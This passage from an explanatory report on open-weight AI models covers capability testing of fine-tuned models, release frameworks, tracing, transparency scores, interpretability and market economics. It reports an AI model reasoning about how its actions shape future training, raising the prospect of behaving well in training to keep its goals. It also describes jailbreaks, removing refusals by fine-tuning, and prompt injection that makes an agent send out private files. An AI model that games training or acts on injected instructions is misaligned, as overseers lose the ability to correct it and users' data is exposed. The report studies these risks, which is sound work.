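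The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Extra training made little difference to gpt-oss's hacking ability, which stayed behind o3's, and no model in the study completed any simulated network attack without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either field, and the company released it.

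When Casper and colleagues published their review in 2026, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a test like this. Wallace and colleagues probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, because they did not give rival open models the same extra training. But they may have underestimated what real attackers could do with the model, because their training data was limited and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the model had only basic tools.

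A reassuring test result can also go out of date, because people find better ways to train and use the released weights. If gpt-oss failed the same test two years later, OpenAI couldn't withdraw it. In February 2026 the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that testers describe the assumed attacker before they begin. The description would cover technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Readers could then see that a test based on an amateur attacker with a month proves little about what an expert team could do in three years.

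### Should open models face a stricter limit?

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues, who work for the safety consultancy Concordia AI and for Z.ai, proposed worst-case testing as a general rule for open-weight models. They would judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced outsider could get from it through further training, and a closed model by how it behaves when its provider runs it with refusals and monitoring in place. An open model would therefore reach a danger limit at a lower level of ability.

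The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a green-zone model, whose risk would be acceptable even after outsiders had modified it. They should restrict access to a yellow-zone model or widen it in stages, and suspend the release of a red-zone model. The limits depend partly on how well society can withstand attacks, so better defences could make a previously unacceptable model acceptable. Models far below the closed frontier need only light checks.

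One objection is that this holds open models to a stricter standard than closed ones, whose safeguards also fail. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (widely effective ways to get around a model's refusals) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that customers can override some closed models' safeguards through the developers' fine-tuning services.

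In a hypothetical example, the danger limit is a score of 50. An open model scores 40 as released and 55 after outsiders do their best to raise its score. A closed model scores 20 while its safeguards work and 60 when someone bypasses them. If the open model is judged at 55 and the closed one at 20, only the open model fails, although an attacker could get more from the closed one.

Judging open and closed models by what a determined outsider could realistically get from them would be more consistent. Testers already do something like this. The official testers of Kimi K3 switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, and Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals in their biology tests, to represent what an attacker might get from the closed model.

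Closed models would often still do better under the same rule, because their developers can block known jailbreaks and close the accounts of people who use them. The Next Web also describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test. The objection is therefore a good reason to be stricter with closed models but a weak one to be more lenient with open ones.

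The framework would also be hard to apply. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor, so two developers could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Allowing for society's defences is sensible in principle, but a downloadable model reaches every country at once, including those with the weakest defences. Z.ai also helped write a standard its own releases would have to meet. The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of careful staging, but testers found the model's safeguards weak.

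### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, the developer gives a few outsiders access, deals with the problems they find, and publishes the weights last. Until then, the developer can still change the model for everyone or cancel the release. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for about two weeks.

Larger trials reveal more faults. Suppose 1,000 testers hold 20 conversations each. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, there is an 86% chance that at least one tester will see it. If it appears in one in a million, the chance is only 2%, but it would still appear about ten times a day once the public was holding ten million conversations daily. Trials also reveal little about deliberate misuse, because a criminal can behave well during the trial or wait for the weights.

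Casper and colleagues discuss several ways to give people more than hosted access without handing over a complete model. In a split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server, so the developer can still cut off access. This is slow because the two parts must exchange data for every token. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing part. A developer could instead release the model in encrypted form and keep control of the step that prepares each request, but current methods work only for models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than gpt-oss-120b has. Locking a model to approved chips would require special hardware that many users don't have.

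Tse and colleagues also suggest controlled downloads for approved users. This is much more practical, but it lasts only until somebody leaks a copy.

### Tracing a model's ancestry

A developer that discovers a flaw after release needs to know which derivative models might have inherited it. Researchers can judge whether two models are related by comparing their weights statistically. A developer can also build a watermark, a hidden identifying pattern, into the weights before release.

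Neither watermarking nor reconstructing model family trees is dependable yet. Casper and colleagues report that watermarks can become undetectable after compression, fine-tuning or merging, which people do for ordinary reasons. Comparing two models takes little compute, but mapping every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and users may upload thousands more models a day. Most methods for reconstructing family trees assume that each model has one parent, so they can't properly describe a merged model. They also have trouble with distillation, where the student may have a different architecture from its teacher.

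Even a fairly accurate test could produce more false warnings than correct ones. Suppose a site hosts 100,000 models and 500 of them descend from a flawed base model. A test that recognises 95% of the descendants and wrongly flags 1% of the other models would give 475 correct warnings and 995 false ones. The developer would need a second check before contacting the models' owners, who might otherwise learn to ignore its warnings.

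Tracing also can't find copies that people keep private, and it doesn't repair the ones it finds. It would be most useful for warning companies that have built on a flawed model without knowing it, since they want the fix. Investigators could also use it to identify the origin of a model on an attacker's computer.

### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 technical problems that researchers have yet to solve.

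| Safeguard | What researchers still need to find out |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter in many languages, in images and for larger models; which dangerous abilities can arise from harmless data |
| Resisting tampering | How to remove knowledge durably; how to change a model's beliefs without side effects; how to stop a model from retrieving harmful information |
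| Testing for tampering | How to build rigorous shared tests; which modifications to include in a worst case; which attacks and defences matter most; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | Whether attackers can reconstruct the withheld part of a split model; how to make split models fast and cheap enough; whether hardware locks or encryption are practical |
| Tracing | How to make watermarks last; how to trace ancestry across millions of models; how to prove affordably that a developer trained a model as it claims |

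The missing tests may be the most urgent problem, because without them developers can't tell which of the other safeguards work. Researchers currently measure attacks by training steps, tokens, computing or effort, so their results are hard to compare. Filtering is also particularly hard for hacking, because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, and Moonshot's modest result is consistent with that concern.

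Developers have published little that would help answer this question. Casper and colleagues checked the reports on ten widely downloaded families of language models from 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, and only OpenAI reported tests of a deliberately modified model. None mentioned training against tampering, staged release or tracing. Some developers may have used these methods without reporting them, and the survey predates GLM-5.3's delay and Moonshot's cuts.

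Companies have limited reason to make their models more tamper-resistant. The work costs money, a determined enough attacker will still defeat the safeguards, and much of the benefit goes to people who aren't the company's customers. Casper and colleagues add that some major developers use legal terms or technical obstacles that make it harder for well-meaning outsiders to test their safeguards. The researchers also want developers to publish their safety methods and test results along with their weights. Moonshot could help other laboratories by showing exactly what it removed and how it made that choice.

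## How much transparency does openness provide?

An open-weight release guarantees access to a model but very little disclosure about it. People with access can run the model, test it as often as they like and alter it. They still rely on the developer to disclose what only it knows, such as what data it used, which tests it ran before release and how customers use the model. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, but nobody can tell from them which documents about hacking the company removed from the training data.

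Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3, for example, lists scores on 16 benchmarks, with details down to the time limits, but includes nothing about the training data or safety tests. The only technical report the card cites dates from February 2026, six months before Z.ai announced the model. Outsiders can run their own safety tests. They can also recover fragments of the training data, since GLM-5.3 sometimes reproduces memorized code, as Pogorelec reported. But these methods don't show what else the data contained or whether Z.ai knew how easily people could bypass the model's safeguards.

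### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they had made public. 34 questions cover data, computing and other inputs to a model, 30 cover the model and its testing, and 36 cover its use after release. Only one question is about whether the weights are public, so a company can't score well just by releasing them.

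The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, and their responses raised the average score by almost ten points.

The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14. The five companies whose flagship models had open weights averaged 50, and the eight with closed models averaged 35. But IBM and AI21 Labs, which both sell mainly to businesses, account for the whole difference. The typical open developer disclosed slightly less than the typical closed one, with a median score of 32 compared to 37.

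The table shows what percentage of the questions on selected subjects five well-known developers satisfied.

| Subject | DeepSeek R1 (open) | Llama 4 (open) | Qwen 3 (open) | Claude 4 (closed) | OpenAI o3 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Properties of the training data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Computing used in development | 44% | 22% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
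| Risks | 20% | 20% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Safeguards | 20% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Monitoring after release | 0% | 29% | 0% | 57% | 71% |
| Usage data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Total score out of 100 | 32 | 31 | 26 | 46 | 35 |

The open developers disclosed more about how they built their models, partly because anyone who has the weights can see a model's size and architecture. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed more about risks, safeguards and use. Only four of the 13 companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release: AI21 Labs and IBM, which had open models, and Anthropic and OpenAI. Only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests.

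Openness can even make it harder for a developer to report how people use its model. Anthropic, whose models are closed, has published an analysis of a million conversations, while the developer of an open-weight model sees only the use of its own service. This only partly excuses DeepSeek and Alibaba, which run popular services and could have reported on those.

The Index measures what companies publish, not how careful they are. A company can sometimes earn a point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the firm that has it. The scores are also a poor guide to change over time. The average fell from 58 in 2024, but 55 of the 100 questions were new and the researchers had made others stricter. Two other changes are better signs that companies have become less forthcoming. AI21 Labs published how much computing and energy went into its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The share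 of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

The Index covers only companies, so it leaves out Ai2, which publishes far more about its models than most developers. Z.ai did not respond to the researchers' invitation.

### Restricted models with an open label

In 2024 Liesenfeld and Dingemanse compared more than 45 text and image generators on 14 aspects of openness, including data, documentation and licence. They found that many models whose developers called them open source released no more than their weights, and that developers often withheld information about training data. They called this "open-washing". The label also mattered legally, because the EU's AI Act treats open-source systems differently. Writing in *Nature* the same year, Widder, West and Whittaker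 objected that people often apply ideas from open-source software to AI systems that don't fit them.

The vocabulary has improved since then. The Open Source Initiative has published its definition, and many developers now use the more accurate term "open-weight". But in its model card for GLM-5.3, Z.ai calls the model an "open-weights model" in one sentence and still claims an "open-source" record in the next, even though the licence sets an extra condition for very large companies.

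Secrecy about data has changed less. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each met one of the Index's five criteria on the properties of their training data, by disclosing its size. IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to release code for both training and running its model. Meta, which still calls Llama open source, fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025 among the six companies in every edition.

Even a strict definition of openness is not a reliable measure of how transparent a developer is. IBM's Granite doesn't meet the open-source definition, yet IBM has the best transparency score. A buyer therefore learns more by asking which components and documents a developer has published than by asking whether the model is open.

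### Studying a model's neurons

Alibaba scored only 26 on the Index, but because it releases weights, outsiders have studied its models in great detail. A language model contains many thousands of neurons, small units that each produce a number for every token the model reads. A strongly positive or negative number usually means the neuron has detected something. Researchers have long struggled to work out what a given neuron detects, because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

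The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence. The paper counts a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. In Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these responses had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

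Many neuron responses that looked unrelated had developed from one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea on another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each token, the researchers switched off the 92.2% of neurons in the measured layers that were responding most weakly. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of what neurons do. Given only a neuron's description, a second model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

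Eighteen days later, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The paper also reported that Goodfire had left one always-active part of the Qwen model untouched. Including that part raised the share of neurons kept from about 8% to 18%. These results complicate the claim that large models are easy to read, though the group hasn't yet tested Cammarata's figure of 90%.

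Other researchers were sceptical too. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

This work required researchers to read and switch off individual neurons, which they can't do through an ordinary chat service. A closed developer could build a service that let approved researchers do both, and that would have been enough for Goodfire's study of a single model. The outside check depended much more on public weights, because it compared models from Google, Alibaba, Ai2 and IBM. The group behind it was posting on the forum LessWrong for the first time, and would have had a hard time persuading four developers to grant special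 access to researchers they had never heard of.

### Reading what a model writes

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, was reading GLM-5.3's reasoning in transcripts from standard tests when it noticed that the model occasionally considered how its actions might affect later training (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). For example, the model sometimes reasoned that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely. The tests did not mention training, and Apollo had not tried to provoke this behaviour.

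A model with harmful goals could use such reasoning to behave well during training so that its goals weren't changed, then pursue them afterwards. In Apollo's examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed Z.ai wanted. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit developed as the model tried to work out how it would be scored in training.

Apollo needed the model's written reasoning for this, not its weights. Any hosted service that shows the full reasoning would have been enough, but some closed developers hide it. To test Højmark and Newman's guess, researchers would need transcripts from training and copies of the model from different stages, but Z.ai's public weights are only for the finished model. Højmark and Newman want evaluators to study this kind of reasoning throughout training, which a developer could allow without releasing anything to the public.

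### Tracing answers to training data

Ai2's OLMo models allow research that weights alone cannot support. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes models trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, and Ai2 released their training data, code, checkpoints and logs. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches such training data for passages matching a model's answer word for word.

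The tool searches a list of every position in the training text, sorted by the words that follow each position. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, like looking up a word in a dictionary. Finding a phrase among 6 trillion positions takes about 43 comparisons, since 2⁴³ is about 8.8 trillion. The tool then picks out the longest matches and ranks the documents that contain them.

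*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to moral judgements by the largest OLMo 2 model, to check whether the model was copying them from its training data. Little of the model's output matched that data in any language. Of the tokens that did match, 86% were in the model's step-by-step reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. The decision's share is small partly because a decision is much shorter than the reasoning before it.

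A match also doesn't prove that a document caused an answer, and the tool misses ideas that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that the tool did much worse than a rival method on longer code passages with renamed variables, because each new name breaks the match.

Open data can also reveal facts that companies leave out. None of the 13 companies in the Index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model, but anyone can check this for OLMo because its training data is open.

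Tracing a model's output to its training data requires access to that data but not to the weights. A closed developer could search its own data and return only the matching passages, though outsiders would have to trust that the search covered everything. Developers also have a reason to refuse, because a match could become evidence in a copyright lawsuit.

### Do many eyes find more flaws?

The open-source saying "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" is too optimistic even for software. It means that if enough people examine a program, somebody will notice each error and somebody will know how to fix it. Yet several teams copied the ShadowMQ flaw from public code without noticing it.

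People do examine the leading open models. In autumn 2026, CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular, Japan's AI Safety Institute, Apollo and Epoch AI all published tests of GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but anyone who distrusts the result can download the model and try the same techniques. Fasano and colleagues also found that the attacks failed against Anthropic's own model, Claude, which outsiders can test only through a service whose rules Anthropic sets.

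Less famous models get far less attention, and most people who download a model want to use it, not test it. GLM-5.3 had about 410,000 downloads on Hugging Face in one month, but only a tiny fraction can have led to a published test.

The number of testers also matters less than it may seem to. If n people work independently and each has a probability q of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is

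*1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

Suppose a public release attracts 500 testers who each have a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 99%, compared with 18% for 20 vetted researchers with the same individual chance. But if training data, checkpoints and help from the developer's staff raise each researcher's chance to 10%, the group's chance rises to 88%. These figures assume that testers succeed or fail independently, which overstates the advantage of a large crowd because people who run the same standard tests tend to miss the same flaws.

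Finding a flaw in a model is much less useful than finding one in a program, because a harmful answer rarely shows which weights to change. A company that runs its own copy of an open model doesn't have to wait for the developer to fix the flaw, as a closed model's customers do. It can add a filter or fine-tune the model itself, but that doesn't fix anyone else's copy.

The usual argument that openness favours defenders is weaker for open models, because when defenders publish a flaw, attackers can use it against every company that hasn't changed its copy. Telling the developer privately before publishing helps less than it does with software, since the developer can warn the big hosting companies but can't reach everyone else.

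The harm done by publishing a flaw depends on the flaw. If testers reveal that a model avoids a political subject, attackers gain nothing and buyers can choose another model. Publishing a new way to get past an open model's refusals gives little to people who run the model themselves, since they can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that people have already made thousands of text models this way. The decision to publish is hardest when a flaw lets an attacker hijack somebody else's system, for example by putting a sentence on a web page that makes a company's agent send out private files. Attackers can practise on their own copy of the model, and the company may have no complete fix.

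### Public release or vetted researchers?

Disclosing information about a system helps attackers much less than giving them access to it. A developer can publish its test methods, the sources of its data and the energy it used without helping anyone break into a system. Writer, which sells a closed model to businesses, scored 72 on the Index, more than twice the score of DeepSeek or Meta. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues think these descriptions reduce security little, if at all. The danger of misuse is therefore a reason to keep some weights private, but a poor reason to withhold information about testing.

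When researchers need to examine a dangerous model directly, vetted access has advantages over a public release. The developer can show them material that public releases usually leave out, including training transcripts and early checkpoints. The developer can also fix a flaw in a closed model for everyone before attackers learn of it.

But the developer usually chooses the researchers. It can turn away critics, restrict what researchers publish or end their access. Outsiders know little about how widely companies grant this access. Five of the 13 companies disclosed that they give outside researchers free credits for their models, and only Amazon and IBM disclosed how many people had special access. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure, which can't earn public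 trust by itself. An independent body that chose the researchers and guaranteed their right to publish would remove much of the problem.

Public weights are better for research that needs many models, repeated checks or contributions from people without connections. Most of that research doesn't require the most dangerous model available, so developers could release weaker models publicly and give vetted researchers access to the strongest. But results from weaker models may not carry over to stronger ones. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so a researcher who studied only the smallest would have badly underestimated how much there was to understand in the largest.

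## What does openness do for innovation and competition?

A company can adapt an open-weight model without special access or paying to train its own, and it can choose among hosts that compete on price. In 2025 customers still spent far more on closed models, but open models' share of use seems to have grown quickly since. The supply of new open models is less certain, because developers pay to train them but often earn little from releasing them.

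### What open weights save

Suppose a base model costs $100 million to train and $100,000 to adapt. If 50 firms each train their own, they spend $5 billion. If they all adapt the same open model, they and its developer spend $105 million in total. These figures are invented, and the real saving is smaller, because without the open model most of the firms would have rented a closed one or dropped the project.

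Open weights also serve needs that are too small or too private for a large developer. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. A law firm can fine-tune a model on its clients' files without sending them to another company. In *中国大模型的集体隐形出海* (王, 2026), Thomson Reuters' head of technology compares using someone else's model to renting a house, and training one's own to buying one. The article reports that Thomson Reuters, the legal AI company Harvey and the programming tool Cursor all switched from closed American models to open Chinese ones as the base for their own models over about six months in 2026.

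Competition between companies hosting the same open model pushes prices down. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found 16 companies selling access to DeepSeek-V3, any of which could undercut the others. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was sold through five channels, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. Rival hosts also limit what an open model's own developer can charge. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first such rise Mozilla had recorded for an open model, but customers could look for another company running the same weights.

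A firm with its own copy of a model is also safe from the provider's decisions and from some decisions by the provider's government. On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't quickly check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports growing interest in open models after the restrictions. Use of the most popular ones rose by more than 90% in June, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. GLM-5.2 also came out that month, so the restrictions may explain only part of the rise.

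### Families of models

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can record which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these records to draw family trees for 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over several generations, including 18 direct derivatives (5 fine-tuned and 13 compressed). *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) counts about 3.02 million parent-child links in a dataset of the same size.

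Laufer and colleagues then compared related models' descriptions, including their licences, languages and tasks. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent were on average more alike than a parent and its child. If developers had made changes at random, the siblings should have been less alike than parent and child, so the result suggests that developers tend to make the same changes.

One of those changes is a move towards English. Derivatives often list only English where their base model listed many languages. Of the models that list any language, more than 75% include English, while 4.4% include Chinese. This doesn't fit well with the hope that open models will mostly serve neglected languages. But the records only show which languages uploaders listed, and a model labelled "English" may also work in Swahili. The counts also don't measure how useful each model is, and one good Māori model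 may matter more to its users than many English models do to theirs.

Licences also tend to become more permissive as models are adapted, and a derivative's licence sometimes allows things that the original didn't. A company that reads only the derivative's licence could break the original one without knowing it. Even a company that works directly from the base model can get into a dispute. In March 2026 Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Kimi's licence requires any product that earns more than $20 million a month to display the Kimi name prominently. Cursor was earning about $167 million a month, 王 reports, and Moonshot staff at first complained that nobody had asked them for permission.

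### Counting downloads

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal logs to study 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 total downloads. For the shares in the table, they also left out downloads of models more than a year old, because many of these come from automated programs. For example, the serving engine vLLM downloads a small old model whenever its developers run their tests.

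| Who uploaded the model | Share of downloads, June 2020 to August 2025 | Share of downloads, last 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals with no listed organisation | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International and online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| Chinese organisations | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| US organisations | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| UK organisations | 5.7% | 3.6% |

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60% of downloads. In the last year of the study, Chinese organisations passed American ones in downloads for the first time, and DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team together accounted for about 14%.

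The national comparison is less reliable than it looks because the table credits downloads to whoever uploaded the file, and more than half of recent downloads are not assigned to any country. The year's most downloaded uploader, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads and mainly repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers. Its compressed Llama models count as international, although Meta trained the originals. China's 1.3-point lead could grow or disappear if each download were credited to the country of the base model's developer.

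Downloads are a poor measure of use. A hosting company may download a model once and serve it to a million people, while a hobbyist may download ten models and never open them. Hugging Face can't count the copies that firms share internally. Closed models have no downloads, so download counts can't be used to compare them with open ones. Longpre and colleagues regard their figures as a guide to trends and relative popularity, not as exact market shares.

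### Counting tokens and money

Nagle and Yue measured paid use instead. Their data covered May to September 2025 and came from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to dozens of companies running open and closed models. OpenRouter handled about 1% of the market or less. Its customers were probably more willing than most to try open models, since they had chosen a service that makes switching easy. Even so, open models processed only 21% of the tokens and earned 4% of the revenue. They cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed models, and scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science.

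Price and test scores don't explain why customers preferred closed models. Among models with similar prices and scores, the open ones were used 63 to 88% less. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was used far more than Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, even though Qwen3 beat it on science and coding tests at about a tenth of the price.

Nagle and Yue then estimated how much customers could have saved. For each week and each closed model, they looked for an open model that scored higher and cost less, and calculated the bill if every customer had switched to it. Spending on OpenRouter would have fallen by about 70.6%. They applied that percentage to an estimate of the whole market in 2025:

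*$35.1 billion × 0.706 = $24.8 billion*

This is a rough upper estimate of what customers gave up, and it isn't a net gain for the economy, because their savings would have been closed developers' lost revenue, some of which pays for new models. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers may have had good reasons to stay with closed models, such as the cost of rewriting software around a new model, worries about security, or qualities that tests don't measure. Customers could also have made some of the same savings by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model. But the estimate leaves out private copies and fine-tuned models, where open weights may be most useful. By the same method, open models had already saved customers much less, between $350 million and $1.23 billion.

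Use has changed a lot since then. The investor Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, reports a later snapshot of OpenRouter in which open-weight models processed 69.1% of tokens. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese developers had made seven of those eight. If open models still cost about 16% as much as closed ones, 69.1% of the tokens would bring in only about 26% of the revenue. OpenRouter's customers may also have become less typical as the service grew.

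In May 2026 SlashData, a research company working with Mozilla, asked 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications which models they used. Of these, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of open-model users had them running in finished products, compared with 63% of closed-model users. The most common difficulty was the cost of computing and infrastructure, which 27% named. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla campaigns for open source, but it also published the figures that were less favorable to open models.

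### Why give a model away?

A developer that releases its model's weights lets other companies sell the same model. Those companies don't have to recover the cost of training, so they can charge little more than it costs them to run the model. If the developer matches their price, it has almost no money left over to train its next model.

A popular open model may still benefit its developer in other ways, by attracting investors and staff, bringing customers to the developer's cloud service, and leading outsiders to build tools for the model. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated the size of these incentives using an economic model in which developers choose how much to release and firms choose which AI model to build on. They found that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Developers who release weights must therefore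 be counting on later gains, or be making a mistake.

Those later gains are worth more to a company that is behind. A little-known developer can win users quickly by giving away a good model, while the leader already has users and would mostly be helping its rivals. *Open and Closed* (O'Grady, 2026) found this pattern in a survey of 59 American and Chinese models. Closed models led on performance, and 64% of the 42 American models were closed, while all 17 Chinese models were open. The followers may also have lower costs. Artzi's *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* notes that closed developers pay for expensive exploration, which others can partly skip by distilling the results, and that it is hard to tell from outside China how much the state subsidises its laboratories.

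Alibaba's latest release shows how quickly a developer can change course. On 16 November 2026 the company launched Qwen4-Max, its strongest model, only through its own services. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships. But Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, was the first model in the Max series with public weights, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Alibaba's top line was therefore open for one generation, and O'Grady's survey in May was too early to include Qwen3.8-Max.

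Qwen4-Max is an unclear example of a developer closing its models once it leads. It came first on only 4 of the 16 tests in Alibaba's own announcement, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 was among the models that beat it on others. Alibaba may have decided that it could earn more as the model's only seller. It plans to release the smaller Qwen4 models, as 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reports, and it has not ruled out publishing the largest one later.

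Other developers could run out of money while they are still willing to release open models. In mid-2026 Interconnects predicted that Chinese developers of open models would have trouble raising funds as early as that year, and that the effects would appear in their models three to nine months later.

### If the releases stop

Many governments now depend on decisions like Alibaba's. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which are building language models. Of the 40 that explain how, 23 build at least partly on an existing open-weight model, and most of those base models come from a few countries. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October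 2026 by an American security think tank, raises the question of how an end to such releases would affect these countries' control over their own AI.

If open models stopped improving, existing copies would keep working, but they would fall further behind as closed models improved. By Mozilla's figures, closed models can now handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If open models stood still for a year while closed ones kept their current pace, that ratio would rise to about 8.

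A partial stop is more likely, as with Qwen4. Singapore could build on the smaller Qwen4 models or keep the old flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, but the old flagship costs more to run than its successor. On Alibaba's internal test of office work, the average task cost $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max and $1.67 with the newer model.

A country that lost its supplier could move to another developer's open model, pay for a closed service, or train its own. Mozilla describes a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. The Tony Blair Institute thinks building models from scratch is often inefficient for middle-sized powers. Interconnects doubts that any one government could end the supply of open models, because training a model close to the frontier costs little compared with running AI at scale, so another country would eventually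 release one. That could still take a long time. Most of the strongest open models now come from China, and Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government has not settled how to balance openness against control.

### Does openness spread power?

Supporters of open models say that it does. Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter arguing that open weights widen access, encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they use. The evidence on hosting supports part of this. A customer of DeepSeek-V3 who disliked one host could choose from 15 others, and a large enough firm could do without a host altogether. (Microsoft also rents out computers, so it can profit whichever model its customers run.)

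Whether a market looks concentrated depends on which part of it one measures. Longpre and colleagues use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares:

*H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²*

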